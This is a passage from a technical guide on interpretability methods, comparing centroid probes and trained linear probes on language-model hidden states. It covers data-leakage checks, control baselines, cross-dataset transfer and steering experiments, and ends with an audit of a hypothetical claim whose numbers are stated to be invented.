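Cho and colleagues also contrast their method with fitting a universal approximator, a model flexible enough to approximate almost any function. This is a fair criticism of large neural-network probes, but not of linear probes, which are not universal approximators. Tighter clusters would also help a trained linear probe.

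The strongest argument for centroid probes is interpretability. Each centroid is an average of known prompts, and the procedure doesn't search for a direction that separates the classes. When a centroid probe succeeds, its accuracy shows that the class averages of the hidden states are far enough apart to sort new prompts. But because there is no search, a failed centroid probe is only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the class information. When labels are plentiful, Hidden Calibration may well be a worse practical classifier than a trained linear probe.

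### Choosing a probe and reading the gap

It usually makes sense to run both, with shrinkage discriminant analysis as a third option if there are enough labelled prompts.

| Situation | Probe to use | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A few labelled prompts per class | Centroid, or logistic regression with strong regularisation | Centroid ahead: the trained probe is probably fitting noise |
| Hundreds of prompts per class | Both, plus shrinkage discriminant analysis | Trained probe ahead: if discriminant analysis closes the gap, the cause is uneven or correlated scatter; if not, a class may have several clusters |
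| A sweep over many layers | Centroid everywhere, trained probe at selected layers | A gap at only some layers: dips in the centroid curve may reflect scatter instead of missing information |
| A claim that a layer lacks the label | Trained linear probe, then a nonlinear one | Trained probe high and centroid low: the label is available to a linear rule |
| Use on a new topic or style | Both, tested on the new data | Centroid ahead only on the new data: the trained probe may depend on correlations specific to its training set |
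| Changing a hidden state to alter the output | Mean-difference direction first | Trained direction has less effect: some of its weights may only cancel noise |

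## Checking what a centroid result means

Some errors raise the accuracy of both centroid probes and trained probes, so comparing the probes doesn't reveal these errors. Checking the data first makes sense, because a leak between the training and test prompts undermines every later check.

### Splitting by subject

Datasets often contain several prompts about the same thing, such as three wordings of one question or the same review with different demonstrations. A random split then puts near copies of the test prompts in the training set, and these copies move the correct centroid towards the test states.

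Suppose the two classes have identical distributions, so a test on unrelated prompts would give 50% accuracy. The states have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Each test prompt has one near copy, with a correlation of 0.9, among the 1,000 training prompts of its class. On average, the copy adds $0.9 \times 4096/1000 \approx 3.7$ to half the difference between the squared distances to the wrong and right centroids. The standard deviation of that quantity is about 2.9, so the probe reaches 90% accuracy. With 16 training prompts per class, it would be right practically every time.

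Keeping all prompts about one subject on the same side of the split prevents a probe from scoring well by matching subjects. Rana built centroids from questions about half of the people, towns, films and other subjects, and tested them on questions about the other half. If accuracy falls sharply with this split, the original probe was partly matching subjects.

Near copies also make the result look too precise. If each subject has three prompts and the probe's successes on them are correlated at 0.8, the standard error is about 1.6 times what it would be for independent prompts. Rana therefore resampled whole subjects 300 times to calculate the uncertainty.

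### Choosing the layer without test data

Choosing the layer that scores best on the test prompts inflates the reported accuracy, because the choice partly reflects luck. With 100 test prompts split evenly between two classes and no label information in any layer, each layer's accuracy would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent layers would then score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. It shows up as a drop in accuracy when the experimenter tests the chosen layer on fresh prompts.

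To avoid this, Rana split the training subjects in half again and used only those two halves to find the onset layer, where the answer suddenly becomes readable. The peak accuracies of 86–94% are maxima over layers, so they could be slightly biased. But at a fixed depth of 90%, accuracies are also 86–94%, and each model is within 2 points of its peak.

### Shuffled labels and text alone

Shuffling the labels should bring accuracy down to chance. How to shuffle depends on the structure of the data. If the experimenter shuffles the labels prompt by prompt, near copies get unrelated labels and the test misses the leak described above. If all the prompts about one subject keep a common random label, a leaky split gives an accuracy well above chance. (The control tasks for flexible probes use the same idea.)

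Rana gave each question the answer from a different fact of the same kind and used that answer for every wording of the question. Readability fell to 6–8%, about what guessing among 10 to 24 candidates should give.

Shuffling can't detect whether a label is easy to guess from the question's text, such as from a name that sounds Japanese, because it also breaks the link between text and label. Rana tested for this by replacing each hidden state with a vector based on the question's spelling. The vector contains counts of two- to four-character sequences, with common sequences given less weight, compressed to 256 numbers. With these vectors, the same centroid procedure reached 11–18%, far below the peaks.

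This gap is good evidence that the model added information to the hidden state, although the spelling vector can't represent everything a reader might associate with a name. For film reviews, the text baseline would be much stronger, since words such as "dull" and "warm" suggest the label. A probe that barely beats word counts may be detecting little more than vocabulary. It helps to test both the probe and the baseline on reviews whose individual words are misleading, such as one containing "without a dull scene".

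### Other questions and wordings

Prompts with the same label can share other features, such as subject matter or phrasing, and their centroid reflects those features too. Testing the centroids on prompts without these shared features shows whether accuracy depends on them.

Besides the test on types of question described earlier, Rana ran one on wording. The table shows readability at 90% of depth:

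| Centroids | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| From one type of question, tested on others | 91% | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| From plain questions, tested on rewordings | 94% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Answer words' output directions removed | 94% | 90% | 91% | 85% |

A language model without access to the answers reworded the questions. For example, it turned a plain question about citizenship into a polite request that begins with "Hi". Rewording had almost no effect on the results. The type of question mattered more, especially in the smallest model. The test of question type left out sports because all the sports questions are of one type.

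Another test keeps the question fixed and changes the model. When two models answered the same question differently, Rana compared each model's state with that model's own centroids for the two answers. At the onset layer, the state was closer to the centroid for the answer that model gave in 66–88% of cases, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance. The question's text alone can't explain this result.

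### Removing the label words

All prompts with the same answer also lead to the same output word. A centroid might therefore represent only the direction that raises this word's score. To test this, Rana took the unembedding vectors of every token in the 62 answer names, scaled them as the final normalisation does, and computed an orthonormal basis $B$ for them. The experiment then replaced each state with

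$$h' = h - BB^\top h$$

which has no component along any of those vectors, and computed the centroids again. Readability hardly changed, as the last row of the table shows.

The running example works the same way. If $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ is (1,1), removing this direction leaves only the difference between the two coordinates. The positive states then have the values 2, 4 and 0, and the negative ones −2, −5 and −2. The centroids are 2 and −3, and the boundary at −0.5 still classifies all six states correctly.

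If accuracy drops sharply in this test, the probe is mostly measuring the score of the output word. If accuracy stays high, the centroids contain something else, but that could still be a plan to produce the word. Rana points out that the model could form such a plan in its middle layers along quite different directions, and that these tests can't distinguish the plan from a representation of the answer itself.

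### True answers and given answers

The claim a centroid result can support also depends on what the labels represent. For instance, Rana's centroids for the answers the model gave predicted its reply better (86–94%) than centroids for the true answers predicted the facts (61–75%).

The lower range is still above the models' own accuracy on plain questions, which was 48–67%. But the probe chooses from a short list of candidates and the models don't, and the two figures cover different sets of questions, so the gap doesn't establish that the hidden states contain correct answers the models fail to output.

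Rana's analysis of near misses is more informative. A near miss is a question that the model answers wrongly but gets right as multiple choice in at least three of the four orders of the options. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1–2 for near misses and 4–8 for other wrong answers, depending on the model. This rank separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.75–0.82, and the right answer's rank in the model's final output did about equally well, at 0.77–0.82. The hidden state therefore contains information about the right answer in these cases, but the centroids show no clear evidence of knowledge beyond what is in the output.

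### Other datasets with the same labels

A claim that a layer encodes sentiment in general needs centroids that work beyond the dataset they came from. The reuse experiments in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* test this for OPT-2.7B at the last layer. The published table lists gains over ordinary label-word predictions, with the test sets in the rows and the source of the centroids in the columns. Adding each test set's ordinary score gives these values of macro F1:

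| Test set | Ordinary prediction | Restaurant centroids | Laptop centroids | Finance centroids | Tweet centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 20.8 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Laptop reviews | 25.4 | 46.2 | 62.8 | 25.0 | 34.4 |
| Financial news | 28.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 65.9 | 24.3 |
| Tweets | 23.8 | 30.7 | 33.5 | 23.3 | 35.6 |

Centroids computed from laptop reviews keep 75% of the gain on restaurant reviews, and centroids computed from restaurant reviews keep 56% of the gain on laptop reviews. These two datasets come from the same task. Every other pair scores between 23 and 38, while random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33.

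The percentage of the gain that transferred centroids keep can mislead when the gain is small. On tweets, laptop centroids keep 82% of the gain, but the tweets' own centroids score only 35.6, so there was little readable sentiment to transfer.

Low accuracy or macro F1 on new data can also have two causes. The difference between the classes may point in another direction there, or all the states may have moved by the same vector $v$. Such a shift adds $w \cdot v$ to every state's score, which misplaces the threshold but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the running example, moving every state by (−2,1) lowers each score by 8. Two of the three positive states then fall below zero, but all three still score higher than the negative states, so AUC stays at 1. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two causes by reporting AUC alongside accuracy, but not from macro F1 alone.

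### Other numbers of demonstrations

Cho and colleagues also applied centroids from prompts with one demonstration to prompts with four. These achieved 92% of the gain from matching centroids on news topics, 68% on poetry and 46% on restaurant reviews, but only 29% on laptop reviews and 27% on financial news.

On test prompts with one demonstration, centroids computed from prompts with four demonstrations gained an average of 20.7 points over the five datasets, compared with 15.7 for centroids from prompts with no demonstrations and 26.4 for centroids from prompts with one. Cho and colleagues describe the four-demonstration result as much better than the zero-demonstration result, and take this as support for their finding that demonstrations draw the states of a class together. The support is fairly weak, because the four-demonstration centroids did better on only three of the five datasets.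 A result for one number of demonstrations, $k$, therefore needs a new test before it can support a claim about another.

### Moving a hidden state to another centroid

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. Rana tested this by changing the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For questions that a model had answered wrongly, the experiment replaced the state $h$ at one layer with

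$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

where $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid of the model's wrong answer and $c_{\text{right}}$ that of the right one. The model then wrote its reply as usual. There were 121 to 233 such questions per model, and Rana tried seven depths between 20% and 90% of the network.

At 90% of depth, moving the hidden state to the correct answer's centroid corrected 97% of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length changed 14–34% of the replies and produced the correct answer 2–4% of the time. Moves towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer 82–95% of the time, so the effect isn't specific to correct answers. Before the onset layer, moves to the correct answer's centroid corrected at most 1% of the wrong answers.

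Moves in early layers are also shorter, because the centroids are closer together there. To test whether the shorter length explains why they fail, Rana compared moves of similar size. At the last depth tested before the onset, full moves of 5–8% of the state's length corrected at most 1% of the answers. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, half moves of 6–8% corrected 4–16%.

In Rana's experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, moving the state by 17% of its length corrected 36% of the answers at the onset layer, but at most 2% at earlier layers. Enlarging the early moves to 44% raised this only to 4%, the same as for random moves. So just before the onset, centroids can identify some of the answers, but moving the state between them has almost no useful effect. The probe can read information there that the model doesn't seem to use in that form.

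### Does a late move just write the answer?

A late move may work for an uninteresting reason. The residual stream carries the added vector to the output unless a later layer cancels it. Apart from the final normalisation, the move directly changes the difference between the two answers' scores by

$$(u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{given}})\cdot(c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

If this number is large, the reply changes even if no later layer responds to the centroids at all.

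Rana acknowledges that late moves could write the answer directly, but considers the onset and the failure of random moves to be stronger evidence. Random moves should fail whether or not late moves write the answer directly, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given output direction. The sharp change at the onset is better evidence, especially since many layers remain after it. But if early centroids differ in directions that have little to do with the output words, direct writing would also fail early and succeed late.

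A more decisive experiment would remove the answer words' output directions from the move, whereas Rana removed them only when reading the states. If the reduced move still changed the reply, later layers must have converted it into the new answer.

Replacing the label words is another way to separate the explanations. When Tao and colleagues used "cat" and "dog" as the new labels, states transferred at some middle layers produced the answer in those labels at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. Writing the word "true" into the state can't produce "cat", so the later layers must have used the transferred information. Only transfers at late layers gave the results expected from writing the word directly.

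The transferred state might have contained only the text of the question, which the remaining layers then answered. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the source and receiving prompts different tasks. The transferred state still often determined the answer, at about the same layers, although the effect varied more between tasks. They replaced whole states, so their result doesn't show that the difference between two centroids is enough to determine the answer. Combining their new labels with Rana's moves would test that.

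Rana suggests that early moves fail because the answer overwrites them when it arrives, but didn't test this. It's also unknown whether the model needs the difference between centroids to answer correctly, since a successful move shows only that this difference can change the reply.

### An audit of "layer 18 encodes sentiment at 88%"

Suppose someone makes a claim about a 32-layer model. All the numbers in this audit are invented. The dataset has 200 films with four reviews each. Each review appears in three prompts, each with a different set of four demonstrations, for 2,400 prompts in total. The hidden state comes from the final colon, so the embedding of a label word can't leak the answer. The original experiment split the prompts at random and chose the best layer on the test set.

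| Check | Invented result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split by film | Accuracy at layer 18 falls from 88% to 82% | The original figure was too high |
| Shuffle labels by review | 70% with the old split, 50% with the new one | The old split leaked, and the new one doesn't |
| Choose the layer on training films | Layer 20, with 81% on test films; layers 17–24 are within 2 points | Layer 18 isn't special |
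| Use word counts alone | 74% | Vocabulary explains much of the accuracy |
| Test reviews with misleading words | 73% for the probe, 52% for word counts | The state reflects more than vocabulary |
| Change the template's wording | 79% | The result depends little on this wording |
| Remove the label words' output directions | 80% | The centroids aren't just output directions |
| Examine the model's 120 errors | The probe gives the model's answer for 75 | The probe may partly track the reply |
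| Test on restaurant reviews | 58% accuracy, AUC 0.80 | The direction carries over, but the threshold doesn't |
| Remove the demonstrations | 54% accuracy, AUC 0.56 | The claim needs to mention the demonstrations |
| Move states to the other centroid at layer 20 | 64% of answers change, against 12% for random moves | The difference between centroids affects the reply |
| Repeat without the label words' output directions | 41% of answers change | Direct writing can't explain the whole effect |
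| Repeat with the labels "cat" and "dog" | 47% change to the correct new label | Later layers convert the information into a label |

The random moves need more care here than in Rana's experiment. With two labels, any disturbance that changes the answer to the other label counts as a success, whereas a disturbed reply about a country can be wrong in many ways. The 64% therefore means little unless it is compared with the 12%.

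The 120 errors also provide less evidence than 120 independent errors would, because several may come from the same review. Resampling the films gives an interval of 48% to 76% for the share of errors on which the probe agrees with the model's answer, so the agreement could still be chance. For restaurant reviews, subtracting each dataset's mean state raises accuracy from 58% to 72%, which is about the highest accuracy an AUC of 0.80 allows if the scores are roughly normal.

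A defensible version of the claim would be: "In prompts with four demonstrations, class centroids at layers 17–24 identify the sentiment of reviews of new films with about 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for word counts. At layer 20, moving the hidden state from one centroid to the other often changes the model's answer."
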